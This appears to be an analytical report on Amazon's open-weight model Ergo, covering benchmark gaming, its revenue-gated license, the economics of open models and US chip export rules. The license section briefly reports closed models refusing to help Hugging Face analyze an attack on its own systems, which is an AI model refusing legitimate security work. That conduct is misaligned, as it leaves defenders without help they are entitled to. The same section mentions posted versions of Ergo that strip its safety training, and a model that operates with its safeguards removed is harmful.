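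All developers have reasons to do this, but those who release open weights may have stronger ones. Companies often choose a downloadable model from a public ranking, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have large businesses that help them judge and advertise their models. Lambert expects open-weight developers to make progress on version 5 around the turn of the year. Some of that progress would presumably be real, and some would come from practicing the new kinds of task.

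Amazon's table offers some evidence for this suspicion. GLM-5.3 scores 69.5 on DeepSWE, about the same as OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 at 69.2. On AI SWE, which also measures software engineering but has private tasks, GLM falls 11 points behind. Kimi beats every closed model on DeepSWE but trails Opus 5.5 by 27 points on AI SWE. Ergo drops in the same way, even though AI SWE is Amazon's own test.

DeepSWE may also be too easy for the latest models. Eight of the thirteen models score between 67 and 78, and if flawed tasks keep any model from scoring much higher, the best models can't score far above the rest. That would explain why the scores are so close together, but not why the open-weight Kimi is at the top.

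Artificial Analysis's results for Kimi raise the same question. In October, Kimi led all models on the public Terminal-Bench 4.0 but scored 25.5% on the private FrontierCode 2.0, where Opus 5.5 led with 46%. However, the tests measure different things. An agent passes a Terminal-Bench task if its solution works, while FrontierCode's graders decide whether a project's maintainer would accept the change. Working code can fail FrontierCode because it is badly organized or changes more than it should. Kimi may be better at writing code that works than code that other people want to maintain.

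The gap isn't always wider on private tests. Artificial Analysis found the largest differences between Kimi and the leading closed models on two public tests, HLE-Diamond (37% for Kimi, 68% for Opus 5.5) and Terminal-Bench-Science (34% for Kimi, 63% for GPT-6 Astra). Terminal-Bench-Science is so new that developers have had little time to prepare for it, but the original exam behind HLE-Diamond has been public since early 2025. Kimi came within about 5 points of the leader on AutomationBench-AA, which is private. Training toward tests probably inflates some scores, particularly in coding, but the closed models also seem to be ahead in science and factual knowledge.

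Artificial Analysis began giving more weight to held-out tests in September "to prevent gaming", and by version 5 they made up 60% of the score. The drawback is that outsiders can't check the questions for mistakes, which are common in tests. In preparing version 5, Artificial Analysis had to revise ambiguous and erroneous questions in AA-Omniscience, one of its own private tests. When a test is public, developers who lose points to a bad question have a strong reason to look for it.

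Private tests also require people to trust the tester. Artificial Analysis doesn't sell a language model, which makes it a better judge of Ergo than Amazon is, but it does work with developers, such as when it partnered with NVIDIA to evaluate Nemotron 3 Ultra before the release. Its public sample of AA-Omniscience questions is a reasonable compromise. Outsiders can check the sample for faults, although developers can also use it to write practice questions.

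Keeping questions secret doesn't stop developers from training models on the general format. Anyone can read that AutomationBench-AA consists of business-software jobs and build similar ones. This training is good for customers if it makes the model better at their own jobs, but it makes a high score weaker evidence of how the model would handle unfamiliar work.

### Agent Arena

Agent Arena combines users' experience with records of whether models completed their tasks, drawn from millions of sessions, instead of using a fixed set of questions. EconoTimes' *Amazon Ergo Enters Three AI Testing Arenas With 1.1 Trillion Parameters* (2026) reported that Ergo's score was still pending on the day of its release. By 4 December it had 1,108 points and ranked first among American open-weight models, fourth among all open-weight models and 32nd overall, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops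 U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026).

This result is less impressive than Ergo's second place in most of Amazon's tests. Three open-weight models rank above Ergo, and its 4-point lead over Inkling 2 Small could easily disappear as more people use Ergo. Inkling is still ahead in general chat. In Amazon's table, by contrast, Ergo beats Inkling by 14 points on AI SWE and completes more than three times as many tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

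Both results can be right. People probably bring Agent Arena many jobs that either model can do, so Ergo's advantage on difficult jobs matters less often there. If so, a company with mostly routine work has little reason to choose Ergo over Inkling for its abilities, particularly as Inkling is much smaller, with 594 billion parameters in total and 17 billion active.

Agent Arena's results do support Amazon's claim about cost. Ergo's median cost was $0.28 per task, about 40% less than the $0.47 of MiniMax-M4, previously the cheapest open-weight model on that measure. Ergo's median is also a fifth of the average cost on AI SWE, which suggests that the typical Agent Arena task is much shorter than the ones Amazon used to test its model.

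## Whether the license lets Ergo replace Chinese models

Ergo scores well enough to replace a Chinese model in many jobs, and Amazon's license lets most companies use it for free in the same ways they were using the Chinese one. The main exception is for large companies that sell access to models. They need a separate contract with Amazon first.

### What the license allows

Amazon wrote its own license for Ergo. It charges no license fee for running, modifying, fine-tuning or redistributing the model, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Cornelißen adds that a company may sell modified copies as long as it includes the license with each one. The company doesn't have to credit Amazon, so it could sell a fine-tuned Ergo under a different name.

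According to KBY Technologies' *Amazon Ergo Open-Weight Model*, Amazon confirms in its published answers about the license that customers can run Ergo on another cloud or on their own servers. The license does forbid using Ergo to reconstruct its training data.

Cornelißen also found two gaps in the license. It has no rule on whether a company may train other models on Ergo's outputs. A company that wants to distill Ergo into a small, cheap model for one job is probably free to do so, but its lawyers would prefer explicit permission. The license also names no governing law or court for disputes. Licensees in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain contract with an Amazon company in Luxembourg, which narrows the possibilities but doesn't settle which law or court applies.

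Every licensee must also follow Amazon's acceptable-use policy. Much of it is standard, such as the bans on fraud and on attacking other people's systems. For decisions about credit, medicine, employment or law, Amazon requires human oversight, testing and notices to end users. Amazon also states that it did not design or test Ergo for uses that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. In Cornelißen's reading, whoever builds such a system carries the risk alone, so the statement is more of a warning than a ban. Ergo also isn't meant for people under 18, which would be a problem for a company that makes homework software.

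The rules are least clear about changes to the model's safety training. Amazon lets customers adjust it for work such as content moderation, where a model has to read material it might otherwise refuse, but forbids them to circumvent it on purpose. Cornelißen notes that people have already posted versions of Ergo on Hugging Face that deliberately circumvent the safety training, and that anyone who uses them breaks the license.

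The license doesn't clearly allow or forbid some legitimate work. When Hugging Face's staff analyzed the July attack on their systems, they used GLM because Claude and GPT refused to help. If Ergo refused a similar request, a security team would have to work out whether Amazon's rules allow it to retrain the model to comply. Amazon can't see a model running on somebody else's servers, so KBY Technologies considers the rule more a statement of intent than a control. But a bank's lawyers will still expect the bank to follow it.

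### Who needs a separate agreement

On the podcast with Lambert, Brand said Ergo had a "revenue-sharing license". "Revenue-gated" is more accurate. A company needs a separate agreement with Amazon only if it meets both of these conditions:

- It offers Ergo, or a customized version, as a model service through an API (a connection that lets other companies' software send requests to the model) or another hosted endpoint.
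- The combined gross revenue of the company and its affiliates exceeds $20 million in any 12 consecutive months.

The Rundown AI, Cornelißen and KBY Technologies all describe this rule, and none mentions a share of revenue. Amazon could still ask for a share in the separate agreement, charge a flat fee, or charge nothing. Companies rarely publish such contracts, so outsiders may never learn what a host pays.

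The threshold counts all of a group's revenue, not just what it earns from Ergo. As Cornelißen points out, a large group that sells a model service on the side will exceed it easily. Any 12 months in a row count, so a fast-growing host can pass the threshold before its financial year ends. A host with steady revenue of $1.7 million a month would pass it within its first year.

Some revenue limits affect far more companies. Under Liquid AI's *LFM License*, a company with more than $10 million in revenue needs a commercial license to keep using the models. Liquid AI exempts qualified nonprofits that use them for research or other non-commercial purposes, and it allows large sites such as Hugging Face to offer the files for free download. A manufacturer with $50 million in revenue would have to negotiate with Liquid AI before using its models internally, but could use Ergo without contacting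 Amazon.

### A bank, a start-up and a hosting company

A bank of any size can run Ergo on its own servers without a separate agreement, because internal use doesn't count as selling a model service. Most of its legal work will concern the acceptable-use policy. Using Ergo to write software or search internal documents should raise few problems. If the bank uses Ergo to help decide who gets a loan, it has to keep a person in charge, test the system and inform the people affected. In the EU, assessing an individual's creditworthiness is generally a high-risk use, and Amazon didn't test Ergo for that purpose.

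Customers who rent Ergo on Bedrock come under AWS's ordinary terms instead of the open-weights license. KBY Technologies reports that AWS's indemnity covers Ergo's outputs there. An indemnity is a promise to cover certain legal costs, such as those of a lawsuit over copyrighted text in an answer. If the bank runs the downloaded model instead, it presumably lacks this protection, and the hosting test that Gupta cites suggests it may also pay more. Downloaded Chinese models don't normally come with an indemnity either, so the lack of one is a reason to rent Ergo but not to prefer GLM.

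In several countries, the savings banks in a banking group are separate companies that share an IT provider. If the provider runs Ergo for all of them, it may be selling a model service to outsiders, so it should ask Amazon before it starts.

A start-up can build Ergo into a product and sell it without a separate agreement, even after the start-up's revenue passes $20 million. Cornelißen's example is a support chat inside a company's own software. The terms are different if the start-up also lets other developers send requests directly to its version of the model.

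Suppose a start-up with $3 million in revenue fine-tunes Ergo on tax law. It sells both a tax program that uses the model and API access to the model itself. With that little revenue, it doesn't need Amazon's agreement for either. If an accounting firm with $500 million in revenue buys the start-up, the two companies' revenue counts together, so they need Amazon's agreement to sell API access but still not to sell the tax program. The start-up could also sell copies of the model for customers to run themselves, which the license allows at any revenue, although few customers will have the hardware.

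The line is harder to draw for products that are little more than the model, such as a general chat assistant. A start-up selling one should ask Amazon before its business depends on the answer.

A large hosting company has to sign an agreement with Amazon before it can offer Ergo, and Amazon sells the same model on Bedrock. AI Founders' *Amazon's Ergo Is Free to Download* (2026) makes this its main criticism. Open weights usually lead to many hosts competing on price and region, but with Ergo, Amazon controls that competition. Amazon could refuse to sign with a rival, charge a fee too high for the rival to undercut Bedrock, or take months to reply.

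Amazon doesn't seem to have kept competitors out so far. Eight other providers were offering Ergo two days after its release, one for 10% less than Bedrock. Any provider that exceeds the threshold must already have an agreement, unless it is ignoring the license. But small hosts don't need one, so the number of providers doesn't show how Amazon would treat Google or Microsoft.

A customer can probably still rent servers from a rival cloud and install Ergo itself, since the customer is then the one running the model. This suits a company with its own engineers and a steady workload better than one that wants to pay by the token. For example, a European company may need its data to stay in the EU, which AWS doesn't currently offer for Ergo. It can use a small European host freely, but a large host needs Amazon's signature first.

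### How the other licenses compare

Several of Ergo's rivals come with simpler terms. The MIT and Apache licenses let anyone use, change and sell a model, including as a hosted service, as long as they keep the license text and copyright notices. Both licenses are worded for software and date from long before developers released model weights. Lambert and Brand also discussed OpenMDW, a license the Linux Foundation published in 2025, which is about as permissive but explicitly covers a model's weights, data and documentation as well as its code. It also places no restrictions on the model's outputs, while Amazon's license has no rule about them.

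| Model | Country | License | Revenue gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo | United States | Amazon's own | Yes, for hosts above $20 million |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | Probably similar to Kimi K3's | Likely, because Kimi K3 has one |
| GLM-5.3 | China | Probably MIT, like GLM-5.3 Flash | Unlikely |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | Probably MIT, like R1 | Unlikely |
| Inkling 2 Small | United States | "Really open", according to Lambert | Unlikely |
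| Nemotron | United States | "Really open", according to Lambert | Unlikely |

The entries for the Chinese models are inferences from each developer's other releases, while those for Inkling 2 Small and Nemotron are based on a remark by Lambert in the podcast. Lambert's October lecture lists a revenue gate for Kimi K3, and K3.1 Pro is the same model with more post-training. DeepSeek used the MIT license for R1 and for its main models later in 2025. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3 Flash*, a catalog page for a sibling of GLM-5.3, lists the MIT license for the model but NVIDIA's own agreement for the download. The terms can therefore depend on where a company gets its copy, so it would need to check the license that comes with the files.

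NVIDIA's Open Model Agreement (2026) is also permissive. It allows commercial use and modified versions, and NVIDIA claims no ownership of the outputs.

The Open Source Initiative's definition for AI requires detailed information about the training data, so a model released only as weights isn't open source even under a permissive license, as the consultancy IntuitionLabs points out. Ergo fails to meet the definition in a second way, because its acceptable-use policy restricts how people can use the model.

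A large hosting company that replaces GLM or DeepSeek with Ergo would probably take on a license restriction it didn't have before, while one that replaces Kimi would probably exchange one restriction for another. Either could choose Inkling 2 Small or Nemotron to get an American model on open terms, but both models are weaker than Ergo on most tests.

### How revenue gates came back

Brand is broadly right that open licenses spread after DeepSeek R1 and that revenue gates are now returning. Before R1, Meta's Llama license required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, and Alibaba set the threshold at 100 million for its largest Qwen2.5 model. DeepSeek released R1 under MIT in January 2025. By August, Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss had come out under Apache, and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 had come out under MIT.

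Not every developer switched. Meta kept its limit for Llama 4. Moonshot released Kimi K2 under the MIT license with one added condition: products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the model's name.

Amazon's threshold of $20 million in annual revenue is far lower than these. A great many companies earn that much, while only a handful have the 700 million users that triggered Meta's limit. Kimi K2's threshold was $20 million per month, about twelve times as high as Amazon's, and a company that passed it only had to credit Moonshot. Meta's limit, however, applied to any very large company that used Llama, even inside its own products, while Amazon's applies only to hosts.

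Developers have an obvious reason to restrict hosting companies in their licenses. These companies can offer a new model within days of its release and charge less than the developer, which still has to recover its training costs.

### Why Amazon would want a gate

Brand doubted that income from the license could matter to a company of Amazon's size, and the arithmetic supports this. If other hosts sold $100 million of access to Ergo in a year and Amazon took 20%, Amazon would receive $20 million, about as much as it is forecast to spend on capital investment every 48 minutes in 2026.

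Brand also says that every potential customer has to deal with the legal work, which is only partly right. A bank or start-up can quickly confirm that the gate doesn't apply to it. The acceptable-use policy takes longer to review, and a company has to repeat the work whenever it changes models, which may be every few months if it follows the rankings. A standard license would save most of that effort.

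Lambert replied that Amazon was probably trying to serve "customers already in the Amazon universe". The license terms fit that explanation well. Companies can run and fine-tune Ergo themselves without paying a fee, which gives them the control that Amazon says its customers asked for. Customers who rent Ergo on Bedrock aren't subject to the open-weights license. Its restriction mainly affects Amazon's competitors and the people who buy from them.

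This suggests a better reason for the gate than license income. Amazon gains from cheap models only if people rent the computing power to run them from Amazon. If Google could sell Ergo without an agreement, Amazon would have paid to train a model that brings business to Google's data centers. NVIDIA has less to worry about because it sells chips to most of the competing hosts, which may be why it is more generous with Nemotron.

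The license also limits how far Ergo can spread. If GLM-5.3 has the MIT license, Microsoft can offer it on its cloud without Zhipu's consent, but it can offer Ergo there only if it reaches an agreement with Amazon. Amazon needs to reach companies that buy their AI through Microsoft if Ergo is to replace Chinese models outside Amazon's own customer base. Amazon could make an agreement easier by publishing standard terms for large hosts, so that they would at least know the price before negotiating.

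## Whether American companies will keep releasing strong open models

A company that builds its products on Ergo also needs to know whether a better open American model will follow. Amazon and NVIDIA are the most likely to release one, because both make money when other people run AI models. Thinking Machines and Reflection have to earn enough from their own services to pay for each new model, while Meta and OpenAI have reasons to keep their best models closed.

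Lambert (2026) points out in *How open model ecosystems compound* that developing a leading model takes more computing power for research than for the final training run. A company that stops paying for experiments between releases will soon fall behind.

### Amazon and NVIDIA

Amazon earns money from Ergo when customers use it on Bedrock or rent servers to run it. As long as this continues, Amazon has a reason to release successors, but they only have to be good enough for its customers' jobs, not better than Moonshot's models. Amazon would also want each new model to run best on its own Trainium chips, as Ergo does, because customers who get used to Trainium are less likely to move to another cloud.

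This reason would weaken if Amazon could already rent out every chip it has. A free model couldn't increase sales then, and Ergo would compete for servers with Anthropic's models, which Amazon also hosts. The reason would also weaken if customers were content to run Chinese models on Amazon's servers, since Amazon earns rental income either way. The company abandoned most of the Nova family in 2026, so it is willing to drop unprofitable models.

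NVIDIA has a different worry. In his November essay, Lambert wrote that the company supports open models to avoid depending on a few powerful customers who could develop their own chips. Amazon and Google already have. Open models let thousands of smaller companies run AI themselves, and very few of them will ever design a chip. Martindale (2026) describes a more recent reason in *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington*. The United States has shut down routes for smuggling chips to China, rental prices for chips in Asia have since fallen, and NVIDIA now wants more companies to run models on their own hardware.

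NVIDIA plans to invest $26 billion in open-weight models over five years, according to *Open-Source Speed Demon*. In September it also agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, says more than 200,000 companies use the site, and these are the kind of customers NVIDIA wants. Huang promised that the site would stay open to every developer's models and that nobody would need NVIDIA's chips to use it.

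Kerravala (2026) is right in *Nvidia's Hugging Face deal is a bet on open models*, and the bet includes other companies' models, since NVIDIA also benefits when a company runs Ergo or Kimi on its chips. NVIDIA makes its own Nemotron models partly in case the best Chinese models become unavailable or their makers start designing them for Chinese chips. If Amazon and others supplied enough good American models, NVIDIA could spend less on Nemotron without losing much.

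For now, NVIDIA is continuing to release open models. Nemotron 4 Super, announced on 1 December, will have a new architecture that NVIDIA (2026) says generates tokens five times faster. A larger model, Ultra, and a cheaper one, Lightning, will follow, according to 杨 (2026), in *英伟达发布 Nemotron 4 Super 开源模型*. NVIDIA is developing the family with a group of partners called the Nemotron Coalition, which includes Mistral, Databricks and the security company CrowdStrike. It would be more awkward for NVIDIA to abandon the models if partners contributed data and built products on them.

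Nemotron 4 Super may not improve America's position at the top of the rankings. Its predecessor, Nemotron 3 Super, had only 120 billion parameters, about a ninth of Ergo's total, with 12 billion active. It still beat the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 by 85.6% to 84.8% on PinchBench, which tests how well a model directs an autonomous agent. But Nemotron 3 Ultra, the largest of that generation, came last on all twelve tests in Amazon's table. Nemotron 4 Ultra is more likely to challenge Moonshot, and it has no release date yet.

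### Huang's resignation and return

Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November after press reports about his private life, and NVIDIA appointed its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, as interim chief executive, according to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026).

Lambert's essay, published two days later, warned that NVIDIA's funding would very likely end. He saw open models as one of Huang's more ambitious bets, the sort a founder can make but a caretaker usually can't, and expected NVIDIA's managers to be busy keeping the company stable. He also thought open models had lost their most powerful protector. Huang had been willing to use his influence when politicians or rivals threatened them, and Lambert couldn't see who else would do that in a crisis.

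Huang returned eleven days after he left. On 23 November NVIDIA (2026) announced that its board had voted unanimously to reinstate him, after senior government officials told it that his return posed no national security risk. President Trump had publicly called for his return the day before. Trump added that, according to the attorney general, officials had found nothing to show that Huang had broken the law. By 2 December Lambert and Brand were calling the episode "Jensen's blip".

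Huang's return removes the main reason for Lambert's alarm, but NVIDIA's support for open models still depends heavily on him. A committee of independent directors is still investigating the reported foreign intelligence effort against him, and the government has its own inquiries. Nemotron 4 Super does not show that NVIDIA would have carried on without him, since the company announced it eight days after he returned. NVIDIA had presumably been developing the model for months by then, and it said when he left that it expected its product plans to continue without interruption. He came back before anyone could learn whether his successor would have funded the next generation.

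### Thinking Machines and Reflection

Thinking Machines sells a fine-tuning service, Tinker, and a good open-weight model gives customers something to fine-tune, though the company can't make up the cost of a free model by selling chips. It will therefore probably release models that are cheap enough to customize and run, as Inkling 2 Small is.

However, Tinker doesn't strictly need Inkling. The service has also offered other developers' models, including Alibaba's Qwen, so Thinking Machines could stop training its own models and stay in business. Its founder, Mira Murati, has publicly backed the Nemotron Coalition, in a statement that Pipeline published. If Nemotron became good enough, building on it would be far cheaper than competing with it. Thinking Machines could also keep its best weights private, so that customers could use them only through Tinker.

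Much depends on Thinking Machines' investors. In November, Lambert wrote that a new funding round at a valuation of $40 billion was supposedly settled but wouldn't let the company keep pace with the best closed models for long. The valuation is the price of the whole company, so the round will raise much less. If investors bought a tenth of the company, for instance, it would receive $4 billion, less than NVIDIA plans to spend on open-weight models in an average year.

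Reflection AI is at an earlier stage. It raised $2 billion in October 2025 from investors including NVIDIA, and said it would make money from large companies and governments that wanted to build on models they controlled. It released Beam a year later. Lambert thought Inkling 2 Small was better than Beam, and one release is not enough to judge whether the plan is working. If NVIDIA became less committed to open models, that could hurt Reflection as well as Nemotron.

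Training data may become a bigger problem for both start-ups. In March, Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* predicted that large gaps would appear as the best models moved into longer and more specialized work, in fields such as law and health care. Developers could train coding models on public code, but much of the data they need for these fields isn't on the public web, so they have to buy it or pay experts to create it. Amazon at least has retail, logistics and chip-design businesses that can supply realistic tasks.

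### Meta and OpenAI

Meta once made the clearest case for giving models away, in a letter Mark Zuckerberg published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He argued that Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models, so releasing them cost it little revenue, and that it didn't want to depend on a competitor's closed system. Lambert (2026) still recommends the letter in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*.

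Meta still earns most of its money from advertising, but it now keeps some models closed. It has published the weights of Muse Spark Open but not those of the more capable Muse Wonder Full. When Lambert and Brand recorded their October podcast, Muse Wonder Full ranked just above Kimi K3.1 Pro on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use. Meta might therefore be able to put an American model at the top of the open-weight ranking by publishing Muse Wonder Full's weights. It hasn't done so, which suggests that it will keep releasing weaker models while its best ones stay closed. Meta could change its mind if Muse Wonder Full failed to attract paying customers.

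OpenAI has even less reason to release a strong open-weight model, since it would compete with the GPT models that OpenAI sells. Lambert's October timeline shows no successor to gpt-oss, which was by then more than a year old. OpenAI may still release a successor to win over developers or respond to a Chinese model, but it would probably be much weaker than OpenAI's closed models.

### Who profits while chips are scarce

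Lambert's main economic worry is that open models aren't yet as cheap as they should be. When many companies can host the same model, competition ought to push the price down to little more than the cost of the hardware. He argues that this isn't happening because Anthropic and OpenAI have bought so much computing capacity that smaller hosts struggle to get chips. A host that can't expand has no reason to cut its price to win more customers.

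His evidence comes from DeepSeek, which on 20 October released DeepInfer, the software that runs its own online service (Riley, 2026, *DeepSeek open-sources DeepInfer, the inference framework behind its production services*). According to DeepSeek, one cluster of servers was handling 155 trillion tokens a day. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek把自家“印钞机”开源了，这才是真的OpenAI* (2026) calculates that each chip would bring in $38 an hour even if every customer paid the lowest off-peak price. The article also quotes an online commenter's estimate that other hosts could use the software to earn gross margins above 90%.

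A 90% margin on revenue of $38 an hour would mean a chip costs $3.80 an hour to run. Competition could then cut the price of tokens by up to 90% before a host as efficient as DeepSeek lost money. But the margin depends on keeping the chips busy. A host that sold a fifth as many tokens per chip would take in $7.60 an hour and keep half of it, and one that sold a tenth as many would only break even. According to 凤凰网, developers used to keep secret how they served models efficiently, and some smaller hosts used so little of their chips' capacity that token sales didn't cover the electricity bill. The 90% is one commenter's figure, so these calculations only illustrate how much efficient serving matters.

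Lambert thinks closed laboratories will win if these conditions last, partly because of their scale. They have enough customers to keep their chips in use, and they can design the model, the data center and sometimes the chips to work together. They also keep the profit and can spend it on the next model. When an independent host serves an open-weight model, the host keeps the profit, and the developer may get nothing. In Interconnects, Lambert has predicted that the leading closed laboratories will form an oligopoly much like the one in today's cloud market, with a separate economy developing around open models.

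Ergo's early prices fit Lambert's account, since even the cheapest host undercut Amazon by only 10%. But those prices are from two days after the release, which left very little time for a price war, and Amazon's license discourages large hosts from starting one.

High margins threaten some American developers more than others. Amazon hosts its own model and keeps the profit, and NVIDIA can charge more for chips when its customers are doing well. Scarcity therefore hurts start-ups and the companies that use open models more than it hurts Amazon and NVIDIA, the two developers with the most money. Revenue-gated licenses also make more sense than Brand allowed, at least for a start-up, because scarcity gives hosts large profits to share.

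In his October essay on the Intelligence Index, Lambert wrote that shrinking margins would be a sign that the open-model economy was starting to work. Customers would benefit, but a developer that relies on a share of hosts' revenue would earn less and need many more customers to make up for it.

### How much companies use open models

The case for funding open-weight models would fail if few companies used them. Use is substantial, but the figures vary widely. According to the investor Tunguz (2026), open-weight models handled 69.1% of the tokens from named models during one week in mid-2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. That is more than twice the share that Databricks recorded on its gateway, even in November.

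The difference probably comes from their customers. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices and switch models quickly, while Databricks mostly serves established companies. Token share also overstates open-weight models' share of spending, because they tend to be cheaper. If their tokens cost a tenth as much as closed models' tokens, their 69.1% of OpenRouter's volume would account for only about 18% of its customers' spending.

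Lambert maintains a public dashboard of such figures and considers all of them "incredibly imprecise". *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) estimates the size of the market mainly from three start-ups that host open models, Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI. Amazon and Microsoft probably do a lot of hosting too, but Lambert hasn't seen either publish separate figures for open models. Companies that run a model on their own servers don't appear in any of these counts.

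Comparing countries is harder still. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found that new Chinese models accounted for about 17% of downloads on the site in the year to August 2025, and American ones for 15.8%. Those figures predate Kimi K3, Ergo and most of the other models that matter now. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, because an automated system may fetch the same small model thousands of times, while a host can download a large one once and serve a million people.

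Much of the growth on Databricks and similar services nevertheless probably came from Chinese models, because they lead in quality. This matters less to Amazon and NVIDIA, since both can profit when an American company runs Qwen or Kimi. Thinking Machines and Reflection would lose more, because they need customers to choose them over a free Chinese alternative. Amazon will be able to see from Bedrock's records whether customers are choosing Ergo over Chinese models, but outsiders may have to judge by whether Amazon releases a successor.

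### Government support

The American government has encouraged open models more with words than with money. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the government to create a supportive environment for them, partly because they could become global standards. A month later the National Science Foundation committed $75 million to a five-year project at Ai2 to build fully open models for science, and NVIDIA added $77 million. The government's contribution averages $15 million a year, roughly what NVIDIA plans to spend on open-weight models each day.

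NVIDIA now presents its models as a national project. According to 杨, NVIDIA vice president Kari Briski said at the Nemotron 4 announcement that open models were essential to American leadership. Trump's support for Huang shows that NVIDIA has allies in the White House, but Trump was defending the head of the world's most important chip company, and his reported remarks didn't mention open models.

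Lambert worries more about what governments might forbid. In the November essay he expected politicians who consider open models unsafe, but know little about their benefits, to pass hastily written state laws and then national ones. He thinks a major cyberattack using a popular Chinese model is only a matter of time, and it would strengthen their case. Their concern is reasonable because a developer can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. But a law aimed at open weights in general would also cover American models.

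Amazon might be among the first to stop releasing weights under such a law. It could offer Ergo's successor only through Bedrock and still charge customers to use it, so even a modest legal risk might outweigh what it gains from the downloads. Reflection would find it much harder to stop releasing weights because it promises customers models they can control.

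## Whether Chinese laboratories will keep their lead, and whether Americans may use their models

Amazon and NVIDIA could fund open models for years and still trail Moonshot. Much depends on the Chinese laboratories, which have too few good chips and may soon find it harder to learn from American models. Even if the Chinese models stay ahead, Washington could stop American companies from using them.

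### Fewer chips

In *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, Mallaby interviewed Jordan Schneider, founder of the newsletter ChinaTalk, in late July 2026. Schneider estimated that the rest of the world had 10 to 12 times as much AI computing power as China, in both chips and cloud capacity. He expected this gap to matter more in the long run than which country had the best model, because he thought China could roughly match America in data and research ideas.

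A laboratory with fewer chips can run fewer experiments. It can also do less reinforcement learning, because a model has to write out a huge number of attempts before it learns much. Serving customers takes even more computing power than training, according to Schneider, but a laboratory that publishes its weights can leave much of that work to others. An American cloud company can run Kimi for American customers on chips that Moonshot isn't allowed to buy.

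So far the chip shortage hasn't made China's lag grow steadily. Schneider estimates that since ChatGPT came out, the lag has gone from 18 months to nine, back up to 12 and then down to perhaps six. China was short of chips for most of that time, so chips alone can't explain the changes.

Chinese companies also have more chips than the export rules suggest. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the restricted NVIDIA chips that ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts. If each chip uses 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is between 750,000 and a million chips.

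The public evidence comes from trade statistics. The value of the servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Some mismatch is normal, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was first shipped. If a Taiwanese server travels through Malaysia, China counts it as an import from Taiwan, while Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia. The same customs category includes ordinary servers, which China can import legally, but the ones arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than most ordinary servers. This is good evidence of large-scale diversion, though the 1.5-gigawatt estimate also depends on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers.

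The United States allows some chip sales to China. Since January 2026, it has considered applications to export chips such as NVIDIA's H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Sellers must first show that the United States has enough of the chips and have them tested there.

### The rule on renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent them in another country. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, had begun mapping these rentals after Kimi K3 drew attention to them. BIS had already acted in May against chip sales to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries. investingLive (2026) cited one industry source's estimate that hundreds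 of thousands of chips might have gone to such subsidiaries within a year.

The rule on rentals took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, which is unusual for an export rule. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center if it knows the center will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", and that data centers are counted together if they are networked to work as one.

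A chip's rating in these units is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its rating is about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals the combined rating of about 760 H200s.

A laboratory with 760 H200s has too few to train a leading model. Training a model with 104 billion active parameters, as many as Kimi K3 has, on 30 trillion tokens would take about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, at six operations per active parameter per token. At 40% of their top speed, the 760 chips would need about two years, not counting reinforcement learning or experiments.

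The threshold is less of an obstacle to serving customers than to training. It equals a little over 200 of the newer B300s, and eight of those can run Kimi K3. A Chinese company could probably rent a few servers at each of many unconnected sites, which would work for answering requests but not for a large training run. This may be why SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories could move their training to China and keep serving customers from abroad, as AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports.

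The rule also requires licenses for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. According to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), American companies there are exempt if the exporters file monthly reports. The recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are also exempt.

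Nobody knows exactly how much computing power Chinese laboratories will lose. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that BIS did not estimate how much they were renting. AIAIAI.FYI cites SemiAnalysis's count of $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule came out. Nanos and colleagues mention reports that data center operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their NVIDIA chips, and that banks have paused loans for such projects. The rule has frightened the industry, but some of that business might have been for companies that don't develop language models.

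Critics of such limits argue that customers who can't rent American chips will go to Huawei or Alibaba instead. Gear Live also cites the Government Accountability Office, which found that BIS was already struggling to police physical shipments. Checking who is logging into a foreign data center is much harder. Nanos and colleagues consider it a large gap that Chinese companies may still build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

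The rule will probably have little effect on the next generation of Chinese models. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a license or stop serving them, and laboratories planning a release this winter have presumably done most of their training. If the rule does slow the laboratories, the delay should appear in models released later in 2027.

### Distillation

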